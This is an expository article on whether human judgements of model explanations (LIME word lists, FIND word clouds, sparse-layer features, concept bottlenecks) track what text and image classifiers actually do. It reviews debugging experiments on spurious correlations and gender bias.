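# Do Human Judgements of Explanations Track What a Model Actually Does? Validity in Model Debugging

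## What do people judge when they debug a model through its explanations?

In explanation-based human debugging, a developer repairs a trained machine-learning model by showing people an explanation of how it works, asking what they make of it, and changing the model in line with their answers. Most of the research concerns text classifiers, which sort documents into classes such as spam and ordinary mail. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) surveyed fifteen natural language processing (NLP) studies of the method in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*. They use "bug" more broadly than programmers do, to mean any contamination in the learning or prediction process that leads a model to predict wrongly or to learn associations that cause errors. These bugs usually come from the training data, so reading the program's code will not expose them.

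### The debugging loop

In outline the procedure has five steps.

1. A developer trains a model on labelled examples.
2. Software generates an explanation of the model: a list of the words that count most towards a prediction, say, or a picture of what some internal part responds to.
3. A person reads the explanation and gives a verdict, for instance that one part looks sensible and another should go.
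4. The developer changes the model. Sometimes that means editing the model's numbers directly, sometimes cleaning the training data and training again, sometimes training under a new constraint.
5. The developer evaluates the changed model on examples held back from training, and may start another round from step 2.

The person in step 3 is often not the developer. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni give the example of a classifier for medical records, where the developers lack the medical knowledge to judge the explanations and have to ask doctors. Other projects have asked crowd workers or the users of an email program. These people may know about medicine, English or what a restaurant review sounds like, but all they know about the model is what they have read in the explanation.

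### One feature in a sentiment classifier

*FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) describes a debugging system using a small classifier as its running example. The classifier is a convolutional neural network, which slides windows of two, three or four words along a text and turns the text into thirty numbers, called features. Each feature rises when the text contains certain patterns. One rises on two-word phrases such as "love love", "love my" and "loves his". The researchers display this feature as a word cloud, with the phrases that raise it most in the largest type. The feature is a component, meaning a part of the model that a person can inspect and remove.

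The rest of the classifier is one short calculation:

$$\mathbf{p} = \text{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the list of features, and $\mathbf{W}$ is a table of learned numbers, called weights, that set how strongly each feature affects each class score. The vector $\mathbf{b}$ adds a constant to each score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

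Here is an example, with invented numbers, of what a weight does. Suppose a review raises the "love my" feature to 2, and the feature has a weight of 0.6 for the positive class and −0.1 for the negative class. The feature then adds 1.2 to the positive score and takes 0.2 from the negative one, a shift of 1.4 in favour of "positive". If the rest of the review leaves the positive score 0.5 behind the negative one, the positive score ends up 0.9 ahead, and the classifier gives the review a 71% probability of being positive.

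Removal, or ablation, means fixing a component at zero or at its average value, so it no longer carries information about the input. If the developer fixes this feature at zero, the gap falls to −0.5 and the probability to 38%. If the feature averages 0.3 over all reviews and the developer fixes it there, it still adds a small constant push towards "positive", and the probability is about 43%. In both cases the review stays the same and only the component changes, so the difference in output is the component's causal effect. For removal at zero, the usual notation is $m(x \mid \text{do}(a=0)) - m(x)$, where $m$ is some measure of the output on input $x$ and $a$ is the component. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues remove a feature by setting its column of weights to zero, then retrain the remaining weights of the final layer on the original data.

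People look for features to remove mostly because of spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label in the training data but that the developers do not want the model to use. In clothing reviews, for example, the phrase "my 3 year old son loves this" is common enough that a classifier can learn to treat "my … year old" as a sign of praise, although a child's age is not an opinion about the clothes. Statistics alone cannot identify a correlation as spurious, because that depends on what the developers want. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a set of biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. Gender then predicts profession perfectly, and nothing in the labels indicates that the model should not learn it, so a person has to make that judgement.

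### Four questions inside one verdict

Someone who looks at the "love my" cloud and chooses "keep" could be answering any of these:

- What does the component respond to?
- What does the model use it for?
- Should the model use it?
- Would removing it help?

For a network this simple, the word cloud is fairly direct evidence of what the feature responds to, since the software only has to collect the phrases that raise the feature's value. The cloud can still mislead, because a single feature may respond to several unrelated patterns and a reader may notice only one of them in a crowded cloud.

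How the model uses the feature depends on the calculations that follow it. In the sentiment classifier, anyone can look this up in the table of weights. A large language model has no such table for a component in the middle of the network, because the component's influence passes through many layers before reaching the output. Researchers studying these models often use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features out of a large set. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input text, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text the model produces. They report that one feature seldom does both well. One feature from Google's Gemma 2 models responds strongly to the word "primary". When the researchers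 amplified it to high settings, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary", instead of writing about primary things. A feature with the opposite profile produced coherent sentences about hair when amplified, even though the words that activated it most had no overlap with the words it promoted.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave a Gemma 2 model the words "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which it continued with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A standard analysis had ranked the model's SAE features by how their activity varied with the answer across many prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, which means that feature had been suppressing the answer, even though removing it disturbed the model's internal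 activity only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example as an illustration after their main analysis, so it does not show how often such reversals happen, but their general argument does not depend on it. Ordinary prompts move a model's internal activity only in certain directions. Two models can agree on every one of those prompts and still react differently when their activity is pushed in a direction that no prompt produces, as often happens when a component is removed. Observing when a feature is active therefore does not, in general, establish what removing it would do. Somebody with access to the model has to intervene, or compute the effect from the model's gradients.

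Whether the model should use the feature depends on the task. "Love my" is reasonable evidence in a sentiment classifier, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues observe that the same word cloud would be a problem in a classifier that sorts products into categories, because the phrases do not distinguish between categories.

A reader can answer this question from the words alone, without knowing anything about the model. Suppose three copies of the sentiment classifier differ only in the final table of weights. The "love my" feature supports the positive class in the first copy and the negative class in the second, and its weights are zero in the third. The software builds the word cloud from the part of the network before the table, so all three copies yield the same cloud. A competent reader of English will say of each that these phrases express praise and belong in a sentiment classifier.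 The reader is right about English, but "the model treats these phrases as praise" is true only of the first copy. The second does the opposite, and in the third the feature has no effect. The wording of the questions put to participants can make this easy to overlook. In the first *FIND* experiment, crowd workers had to say whether a cloud conveyed "positive or negative sentiment in the context of restaurant reviews", which doesn't mention the model. The researchers then compared the answers with the model's weights.

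The remaining question is whether removing a feature would help. Answering it means predicting the result of an experiment, which depends on things that no single word cloud shows. Removing the "love my" feature would change little if another feature responds to "loves it" and carries much the same information. Retraining the remaining weights may compensate for the loss, or may make the model rely more on some other flaw. The answer also depends on which reviews are used to measure accuracy. The "my … year old" feature predicts praise among clothing reviews, so removing it could lower accuracy there and raise it on restaurant reviews. A person can therefore be certain that a model shouldn't use a child's age without knowing whether removing the feature would raise or lower accuracy.

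### From words to hidden features

The gap between these questions has widened as the things people judge have changed. In early systems, people judged the words used by simple classifiers such as Naive Bayes, which keeps a separate score for each word and class. In some studies, participants adjusted a bar chart of word scores that corresponded to the model's own parameters, and they could see on one screen both the component and what the model did with it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME, a method that estimates which words mattered to a single prediction of any classifier. Crowd workers crossed out the words they thought irrelevant, and the developers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the model. In *FIND*, people judged hidden features inside the network, which have no names and which a person can know only through a display of examples. The most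 recent work uses SAE features, which are often easier to label than a network's raw units. Marks and colleagues have a person inspect these features one at a time and remove those that look irrelevant to the task. With each change, people's judgements have depended more on interpretation. A word in a bar chart is the component itself, whereas a label on an SAE feature is someone's summary of texts on which the feature was active.

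### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

Readers can easily confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For the sentiment classifier, a faithful explanation describes the mechanism, the causal process inside the model that produces the output. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even if it is unfaithful or the model's prediction is wrong.

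Jacovi and Goldberg mention systems in which an extra component, trained on explanations that people wrote, writes a textual explanation for each decision. This training pushes the text towards what people find convincing but doesn't guarantee that it reflects how the system made the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to mistake a convincing explanation for an accurate one, and give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because the judge will act on a false belief about the model's reasoning.

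In their view, faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model, loses information, and will be wrong for some inputs. Faithfulness also depends on which claim one is checking. The "love my" cloud may accurately show what raises the feature, but it contains no information about the weights. Calling the cloud faithful therefore doesn't justify concluding that the model treats "love my" as praise.

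Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still treats faithfulness and plausibility as separate dimensions and adds a third, utility, for whether an explanation helps users reach their goal. One chapter checks how reliable existing measures of faithfulness are for one kind of explanation, the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer. The need for this check suggests that faithfulness is still harder to measure than to define.

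### Predicting the model instead of rating it

Asking people whether they like an explanation measures its plausibility. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) lists some alternatives. The simplest is a forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. The paper classes this as a basic test of face validity. In forward simulation, which is more demanding, a person receives an input and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. For example, if the classifier will label an unfavourable review containing "love my" as positive, then "positive" is the right answer.

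Even when people are asked to predict a model's output, knowledge of the task can pass for knowledge of the model. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 reviews correctly. A participant who ignores the explanation and reports the true sentiment of each review will match the model 90 times. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) balance the test items so that the model is right on half of them and wrong on the other half. The same participant would then match the model only half the time, no better than chance. Hase and Bansal also keep the explained examples separate from the test examples, because some explanations include the model's predicted probability, which gives away the answer. They measure how well people predict the model before seeing any explanation, and count the improvement over that baseline as the explanation's effect.

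### What the verdict is supposed to measure

A measurement is valid when it reflects what its users take it to reflect. In the debugging loop, the measurement is a person's verdict, and the developer treats it as evidence about the model, for example that a component is doing something wrong and should be removed. But the verdict may reflect only the person's beliefs about which words go with praise or what a nurse's biography ought to mention. An early study by Stumpf and colleagues (2009), cited by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, gives some reason to expect this, because its participants' feedback drew mainly on common sense and knowledge of English.

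When a developer is deciding whether a model should use a child's age to judge a shirt, people's beliefs about the task are the information the developer needs, and their judgements of explanations may be the only source of it. The mistake is to treat the resulting approval or rejection as a finding about how the model works.

Suppose a reader sees the "my … year old" cloud and rejects the feature. If the model gives the pattern a heavy weight towards "positive", the reader has found a real fault. If the weight is close to zero, removing the feature has almost no effect. The cloud might also show only the strongest phrases, while the feature responds more weakly but much more often to "so comfortable". In that case, removing it damages the classifier. The reader sees the same words in all three cases, so the verdict cannot depend on which one is true. To test whether verdicts track the mechanism,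 an experimenter would have to change what the model does with a component, give readers some evidence of that change, and see whether their decisions change too.

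## What happened when people chose which features to switch off?

Between 2016 and 2022, several research groups let people choose which features a trained classifier should stop using, made the change, and tested the classifier again. The text networks in the most detailed study had only about 27,000 learned parameters, and each had few enough features for a person to look at all of them. The results therefore show how well people chose under fairly easy conditions.

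### Deleting words from a religion classifier

*Why Should I Trust You?*, the 2016 paper that introduced LIME, reports the oldest of these experiments. Its classifier had to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94.0% of held-out posts right, but only 57.3% of web pages on the same two subjects, where guessing would give 50%. The posts contain headers and authors' names that happen to go with one subject or the other, and these clues don't help on the web pages.

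To explain one prediction, LIME generates many variants of the post, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a small linear model to those predictions. The words with the largest coefficients become the explanation. Because LIME samples only some of the possible variants, the list of words is an estimate, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this uncertainty.

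The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who had a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each worker looked at ten posts, with ten words picked out in each, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ten workers took part in the first round, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, without the words that worker had marked. Five more workers then judged each of the ten new classifiers, which produced fifty, and a last round produced 250. By the end, workers had removed an average of about 200 words per classifier, which took just under eleven minutes of human work. Average accuracy on the web pages rose. For comparison, a version that the researchers had cleaned by hand reached 69.0% on the web pages and 88.6% on the posts.

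The workers did not know that the web pages existed, and the researchers describe them as choosing words by meaning alone. So the workers' information about the model came from LIME, which showed them influential words, and they used their own knowledge to judge which of those words related to religion. When the software picked posts whose explanations together covered many influential words, the workers removed more words than when it picked posts at random (200 against 157), and the classifiers improved more.

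At least half of the workers chose 174 of those 200 words, and all of the workers chose 68. The researchers take this agreement as a sign that the workers were converging on similar, correct models. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who share a language would agree that "Keith" is not a religious term even if the classifier ignored the word. The improvement on the web pages is better evidence, because removing the words could not have produced it if the classifier had ignored them all.

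Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni warn that a person who corrects one prediction at a time can make a series of sensible local repairs that together make the classifier worse. They call this risk "local decision pitfalls", and it is one reason to ask people about the parts of a model instead of its individual predictions.

### How FIND turns an answer into a removal

FIND, published in 2020, lets people choose which features to switch off in the thirty-feature convolutional network described earlier. Each feature takes its value from the phrase in a text that raises it most.

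Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had ten Mechanical Turk workers look at each feature's word cloud, but not its weights, and say which class the feature was relevant to. In a task about occupations, the options were "surgeon", "nurse" and "it could be either". The researchers then disabled each feature for which the majority's answer differed from the class that the weights favoured. For example, they disabled a feature whose weights favoured "surgeon" if most workers answered "nurse" or "it could be either".

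The workers judged only the word cloud and were not asked which features to remove. The outcome depends on the model only because their answers were compared with its weights.

The researchers disable features with a mask $\mathbf{Q}$, a table of the same shape as the weights $\mathbf{W}$. The classifier uses $\mathbf{W} \odot \mathbf{Q}$, which multiplies each weight by the mask entry in the same position. Every mask entry starts at one, and the researchers disable a feature by setting its column of the mask to zero, which zeroes its weights.

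The fine-tuning that follows adjusts only the last layer, which has 62 parameters when there are two classes, so it cannot change what a feature responds to. But the training data still contain the spurious correlations, so fine-tuning may put more weight on any unwanted feature the workers left in.

### Surgeons and nurses

The first FIND experiment tested whether people's ratings of the word clouds matched the features' usefulness. The second tested whether people could reduce a network's gender bias by switching off features. The network read short biographies and classified each person as a surgeon or a nurse. Most surgeons in the data were men and most nurses were women, and a classifier trained on such data often mistakes female surgeons for nurses and male nurses for surgeons.

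Two measures captured the bias. The false positive equality difference compares the error rate for each gender with the error rate overall:

$$\text{FPED} = \sum_{t \in \{\text{male},\, \text{female}\}} \lvert \text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_t \rvert$$

Here a false positive is a surgeon whom the classifier labels as a nurse, and FPR is the share of surgeons mislabelled this way. As an invented example, if the classifier mislabels 5% of all surgeons, but 17% of the women and 2% of the men, the measure adds each gender's difference from the overall rate, giving 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15. The false negative equality difference, FNED, is the same measure for nurses whom the classifier labels as surgeons. Zero means that the error rate is the same for both genders. A very bad classifier could also score zero, so the researchers tracked overall performance too, using macro F1. This scores each class on the share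 of its members that the classifier identifies and the share of people given that label who belong to the class, then averages the scores over the classes.

Based on the workers' answers, the researchers disabled an average of 11.33 of the 30 features across three networks trained from different random starting points. Both measures of bias fell, FPED from 0.250 to 0.163 and FNED from 0.338 to 0.149, while macro F1 fell slightly from 0.950 to 0.934. By these measures the procedure worked, although the experiment did not compare it with removing features at random.

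A good deal of bias remained, and the researchers re-examined the word clouds to see why. Some features responded to phrases that combined gender with occupation, such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students". Most workers had judged these clouds relevant to the occupations, and the model's weights linked the features to the same occupations, so the features stayed on.

A feature like this can carry bias even though its phrases are relevant. A convolutional feature adds up a contribution from each word in a phrase before the network picks the highest value. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "surgical expertise" contributes 1.2, "his" contributes 0.8 and "her" contributes nothing. The feature then reaches 2.0 for a man's biography and 1.2 for an otherwise identical biography of a woman, so it adds more to the man's score for "surgeon". The developers would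 want to remove the contribution from "his" and keep the one from "surgical expertise", but the procedure can only keep or disable the whole feature.

The researchers had partly anticipated this problem and firmly told workers not to use gender-related terms as an indicator of one class or the other. A worker who followed this instruction exactly would have given the same answer as one who ignored it, by disregarding "his", reading "surgical expertise", and choosing "surgeon". The instruction kept workers from counting gender in favour of a class but did not tell them to reject a feature because of it. None of the three options let a worker say that a cloud was relevant to surgery and also contained something the model should not use.

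The researchers then asked one annotator to go through the clouds again and be stricter, disabling every feature whose prominent phrases contained any gender-related term, whatever else they contained. The table gives the results for this task and for the abusive-language task they ran alongside it.

| | Original | Workers' choices | Stricter rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Occupations** | | | |
| Features disabled, of 30 | 0 | 11.33 | 12 |
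| FPED | 0.250 | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| FNED | 0.338 | 0.149 | 0.085 |
| Macro F1 | 0.950 | 0.934 | 0.933 |
| **Abusive language** | | | |
| Features disabled, of 30 | 0 | 12 | 18 |
| FPED | 0.232 | 0.303 | 0.205 |
| FNED | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.184 |
| Macro F1 | 0.783 | 0.770 | 0.743 |

On the occupation task, the stricter rule disabled 12 features on average, or 40% of them (the paper's text says 33%), which is hardly more than the workers' answers had disabled. Yet it cut FNED by a further 0.064 and FPED by 0.045. Because the number of disabled features barely changed, the improvement must have come mainly from which ones were chosen. The annotator also had a much easier question to answer, since anyone can check a word cloud for "his" and "she" without deciding what the feature is for.

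### Abusive language

In the abusive-language task, disabling the features that the workers' answers pointed to made the classifier more biased. The network had learned from posts that people had labelled as racist, sexist or neither, and earlier research had found that classifiers trained on these posts tend to flag harmless posts about women. A false positive here is a harmless post that the classifier calls abusive, so FPED measures this fault directly. After the researchers disabled 12 features, FPED rose from 0.232 to 0.303. FNED rose from 0.212 to 0.220, but this increase is smaller than the spread between the three networks and may be noise. The researchers also tested the debugged networks on comments from Wikipedia discussions and report that bias increased there too.

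Again, some of the features that the workers had approved were mixed, with phrases such as "these girls are terrible". A worker who calls that phrase abusive is right, but a feature that responds to it may also respond, a little less strongly, to "these girls are" followed by something kind.

This explains why bias remained, but not why it grew. With 12 features gone, fine-tuning had to fit the last layer to the same training data using the remaining 18, and it may have given the mixed features more weight than before. This explanation is a guess, because Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues call the increase unexpected and did not test for a cause.

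The stricter rule reduced bias, but it hurt performance more than it had on occupations. The annotator disabled 18 of the 30 features, and macro F1 fell by four points on the original collection and by one point on the Wikipedia comments, where FPED barely changed. Gender and abuse occur together in so many of these phrases that disabling the gendered features also removes much of the evidence for abuse.

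A year later, the survey by Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni cited gender bias in abusive language detection as an example of a significant bug on which FIND had worked well. That description fits the annotator's rule but not the crowd workers' choices, which had increased the bias.

### Names, sons and daughters

The third FIND experiment returned to Christianity and atheism, using the same kind of newsgroup posts and web pages as the LIME researchers, but without the posts' headers and footers. The workers' answers disabled an average of 14.33 of the 30 features. Macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on the newsgroup posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on the web pages.

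Removing a spurious correlation should make a classifier worse on data that shares the correlation and better on other data, and the results fit this pattern. Many of the prominent words for atheism in the word clouds were names, including Keith, Gregg and Schneider. These names help to classify posts from the same newsgroups but not other text, so removing them lowers performance on those posts. Most of the gain came in the atheism class, where F1 on the web pages rose by around 15 points.

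The workers did better here than on abusive language, probably because the clouds were easier to judge. Someone who knows nothing about the network can decide that a cloud full of surnames has no bearing on religion, and that decision is correct for a classifier that will have to work on new web pages.

The last task shows that disabling features gains little when a model has no glaring fault. In the network trained on clothing reviews, six features were disabled based on the workers' answers, including the one for "my … year old". Macro F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.856 on clothing reviews, but rose from 0.695 to 0.701 on music reviews and from 0.793 to 0.797 on a mixture of products. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that most of the features were already relevant and usually led the network to the right answer.

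Later tools made this kind of feedback easier to collect, but their published gains do not always come from people's choices. In *XMD*, Lee, Kadakia and colleagues (2022) present a web interface where users click on words to raise or lower their importance, and report improvements of up to 18% on new kinds of text. For the accuracy tests, they simulated the user feedback with existing annotations and a ready-made list of words for social groups. Two graduate students used the interface, but only so that the researchers could time them. The improvements show what the method can do with good feedback, but not whether people would supply it.

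### Image classifiers with too many features to read

Inspecting thirty word clouds is manageable, but Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues note that it would take a lot of human effort to inspect all 768 features just before the last layer of BERT, a standard language network of the time. A typical image classifier had even more, with 2,048 features feeding each of a thousand classes.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and replaced the last layer with one that uses far fewer of them. They fitted it with a technique called the elastic net, which in its simplest form looks for the weights $\beta$ that minimise

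$$\frac{1}{2N}\lVert X^{T}\beta + \beta_0 - y \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert \beta \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert \beta \rVert_1\right)$$

The first part is the error in predicting the targets $y$ from the features $X$ over $N$ examples. The second part is a penalty on the weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The term $\lVert \beta \rVert_1$, the sum of the weights' absolute values, drives many weights to exactly zero, so the model ignores the corresponding features. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, using just 20 to 30 features per class lowered accuracy only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

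When the researchers limited each layer to its ten heaviest features per class, the sparse layer still scored 69.8%, while the ordinary layer dropped to 58.5%. A person who studies pictures of those ten features can therefore see most of what the sparse classifier does, but misses a lot of what the ordinary one does.

Wong and colleagues then asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict the model's behaviour. Each worker saw visualisations of five features that the classifier used for a class, along with their weights, but not the class name. The worker then chose which of three photographs best matched the features. A choice was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the ordinary layer, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The result held whether or not the photograph the model ranked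 highest belonged to the class.

This is some of the best evidence from the period that people can respond to what a model does. Because the class had no name, the workers could not rely on knowing what a quill or a snorkel looks like. Their success also changed when the researchers changed the last layer but not the underlying features. But the workers were predicting outputs, not deciding which features the classifier should keep.

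Wong and colleagues used a different task for that sort of judgement. Workers saw photographs from two classes that strongly activated the same feature, described any pattern the photographs shared, and said whether it was part of the object or of its surroundings. A pattern in the surroundings counted as spurious. The researchers found that the classifier associated chain-link fences with ballplayers, and water with snorkels. Workers only had to answer questions about the photographs, such as whether a fence is part of a ballplayer, which anyone can do. The researchers checked the claim about the model themselves by editing fences and water into other photographs, and the predictions changed to "ballplayer" and "snorkel".

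The researchers also switched off features themselves. For more than 30% of the sparse classifier's mistakes, they found a single feature that corrected the prediction when set to zero. They then asked workers, without revealing either label, whether the pattern in that feature's picture appeared in the photograph. Workers said yes 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a randomly chosen feature. So people could often see what had misled the model once the researchers, who knew the correct answer, had found the feature.

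Word clouds can also mislead people when they are shown without the features' weights. Wong and colleagues examined a BERT classifier for toxic comments that its developers had trained not to treat words for religions, nationalities and sexual identities as signs of toxicity. In the sparse version, such words still made up 43% of the word clouds, but now for the features that counted as evidence *against* toxicity. When the researchers added "christianity" to the end of toxic sentences that the classifier had caught, it labelled 74.4% of them non-toxic. Someone who saw the clouds without the direction of the weights could easily have concluded that the classifier still treated these words as signs of toxicity, when it had acquired the opposite bias.

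### Pruning concepts that already have names

A different design does away with the need to interpret features at all. In the approach of *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), a network first predicts a set of concepts that people have specified, and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to convert an existing image network into this form. Each concept, such as "cat" or "stripes", gets a direction $c_i$ in the network's internal space, and its score for an image $x$ is the projection of the network's representation $f(x)$ onto that direction:

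$$f_C^{(i)}(x) = \frac{\langle f(x), c_i \rangle}{\lVert c_i \rVert_2^2}$$

A sparse linear layer then turns the concept scores into a prediction. (Later work has moved towards finding the concepts in the model's own representations, as *Concepts from Representations* (2026) does.)

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested whether people could repair such a model. They built nine classifiers, each with a planted fault. In one, every training photograph of a keyboard also contained a cat, but none of the test photographs did. For each classifier, thirty volunteers who worked on machine learning saw the ten concepts with the most positive weights for the affected class and chose which to prune. Pruning set a concept's weight to zero for that class, without retraining. The volunteers did not know what the fault was and saw no accuracy figures until they had finished all nine classifiers.

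The thirty participants switched off 3.65 concepts per classifier on average, in about 34 seconds. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 0.620 to 0.719. Every participant improved the classifiers on average, and eight improved all nine.

Unlike the LIME and FIND experiments, this one included a random comparison. When the researchers pruned the same number of concepts at random from the same ten, accuracy fell slightly, to 0.604. The improvement therefore came from the participants' choices, rather than from pruning itself or from drawing on a list of influential concepts. In the keyboard case, random pruning lowered accuracy from 0.520 to 0.412, while the participants' pruning raised it to 0.787.

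That list was all the participants knew about the model. The instructions suggested removing concepts that seemed completely unrelated to the class, and anyone can tell that cats have nothing to do with keyboards. Common sense about keyboards was enough to choose well because the software had already established that the classifier gave each of the ten concepts a positive weight.

Participants did not always remove the most harmful concepts. As a benchmark, the researchers also pruned greedily, each time removing whichever of the ten concepts most improved accuracy on the test photographs. This reached an average accuracy of 0.740 across the nine classifiers, only a little better than the participants. But for a classifier whose training photographs showed couches only with cats, greedy pruning raised accuracy from 0.680 to 0.882, while participants reached 0.751 with the same number of removals.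 At least one of that classifier's concepts was substantially lowering accuracy, and many participants left it in, perhaps because it sounded like something that belongs with a couch.

Even a well-chosen removal can leave the unwanted information in place. Many of these models lost some accuracy by relying only on named concepts, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also built a hybrid version with a second path that passes information missed by the concepts straight to the output. In a separate test where they knew the spurious concept and pruned it themselves, accuracy rose by 0.029 in the plain version and by 0.017 in the hybrid. They suggest that the second path may still carry information about the pruned concept. The classifier could therefore still be using information about dogs after "dog" has disappeared from the list of concepts a person sees.

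## Is agreement with the model's weights a valid standard?

FIND scores people's answers by their agreement with the network's weights, counting an answer as right if it names the class that the weights favour. Whether this standard is valid depends on which question the weights are used to answer.

### Ranking thirty features

Before trying to repair any classifier, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ran a feasibility study to see whether people could judge features from word clouds. They trained networks on only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews for one task and 100 Amazon product reviews for the other. With so few examples, some of the thirty features in each network would pick up useful patterns and others would only fit quirks of the training reviews.

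For each Yelp cloud, ten workers chose one of five answers, from "mostly conveys positive sentiment" through "neither" to "mostly conveys negative sentiment". The researchers scored each answer from −2 to 2 by how well it agreed with the weights. If the network used the feature as evidence of a negative review, "mostly negative" scored 2, "partially negative" 1, "neither" 0, "partially positive" −1 and "mostly positive" −2. The scale was reversed for features that supported the positive class. The researchers then sorted the features by average score and called the top ten rank A, the middle ten rank B and the bottom ten rank C.

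One rank A feature averaged 2.0, meaning all ten workers gave the strongest answer on the same side as the weights. A rank B feature averaged 1.2. Its weights favoured the positive class, and some workers called its cloud positive, probably because it contained "delicious". A rank C feature averaged −0.7 because some workers thought its cloud was positive, while its weights favoured the negative class.

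The Amazon task had four product categories, so the scoring was different. Workers picked the category related to most of the phrases, or "none". The researchers rescaled each feature's four weights to run from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). A worker's score was the rescaled weight of the category they chose, or 0 if they chose "none".

They then disabled the ranks one at a time and in pairs and measured macro F1 on 38,000 unseen Yelp reviews and 20,000 unseen Amazon reviews. The table shows averages over three networks.

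| Ranks disabled | Yelp | Amazon Products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| C | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| B | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| A | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| B and C | 0.705 | 0.754 |
| A and C | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| A and B | 0.599 | 0.556 |

On both tasks, disabling rank A did the most damage and disabling rank C the least. The Yelp classifier even improved slightly without rank C, but the gain of 0.011 is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.04 between networks. The Amazon classifier got slightly worse, and Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues infer that even its rank C features contained some useful knowledge. The last rows of the table support this inference. When rank A was already disabled, disabling rank C lowered the Amazon classifier's score by a further 0.075, so the rank C features mattered more when the better ones were missing.

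### Usefulness and understanding

Each rank contains ten features, so the number of features disabled cannot explain the differences between ranks. The ranking did not use the unseen reviews. The study is therefore decent evidence that features with high agreement scores are useful for the task.

From such a result, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues planned to draw the larger conclusion that people can understand and accurately assess the features from word clouds. But the workers saw no weights, so, as with the three copies of the sentiment classifier, their answers would have been the same whatever the weights were. If someone reversed the weights of five clear sentiment features, the features' scores would flip from around 2 to around −2, the features would drop into rank C, and disabling rank C would now improve the classifier a great deal. The new ranking would be correct even though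 no worker had noticed the change in the mechanism.

The workers judged how clearly the phrases express praise or complaint. A network trained on reviews will usually give clear sentiment phrases sensible weights, so clear clouds tend to score high and muddled ones near zero. Clear sentiment phrases also help classify sentiment. These two facts are enough to produce the pattern in the table without anyone understanding the network.

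A score near zero is hard to interpret because it can mean either that workers find the cloud irrelevant or that they disagree about what it means. Ten workers who all answer "neither" produce an average of 0, and so do five who answer "mostly positive" and five who answer "mostly negative".

The study did not compare the human ranking of features with any ranking made without people, not even with random groups of ten. Software could have measured how closely each feature's value followed the labels in the 100 reviews set aside for development, or disabled each feature in turn and recorded how far accuracy fell on those reviews. With thirty features, either method would take little computing. If such a ranking separated useful features from useless ones as well as people did, the feasibility study would give no reason to consult people.

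People should have an advantage over an automatic ranking when the development data share the training data's spurious correlations. An automatic ranking of the words used by the newsgroup classifier would probably have rated names like Keith highly. The feasibility study couldn't reveal this advantage, because its training and test reviews came from the same collections.

### When the reader and the weights disagree

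In the feasibility study, readers succeeded when their answers matched the model's weights. But when Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe the debugging procedure, they treat a mismatch as a flaw in the network. Their example is a "love my" feature whose weights support the negative class, and they conclude that the model is wrong. That is surely right about "love my", but as a general rule it makes the network and its readers the standard for judging each other, using the same comparison.

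The rank C feature that averaged −0.7 is a real case. Its weights were 0.209 for the positive class and 0.385 for the negative class, while some workers thought the cloud was positive. At least three explanations fit:

- The workers misread the phrases. Something like "would be nice" looks positive in a word cloud but mostly turns up in complaints.
- The network learned the wrong lesson. Among 500 reviews, a phrase of praise can easily occur more often in the bad ones by chance.
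- The cloud gave a poor picture of what the feature responds to, so the workers and the network were in effect dealing with different things.

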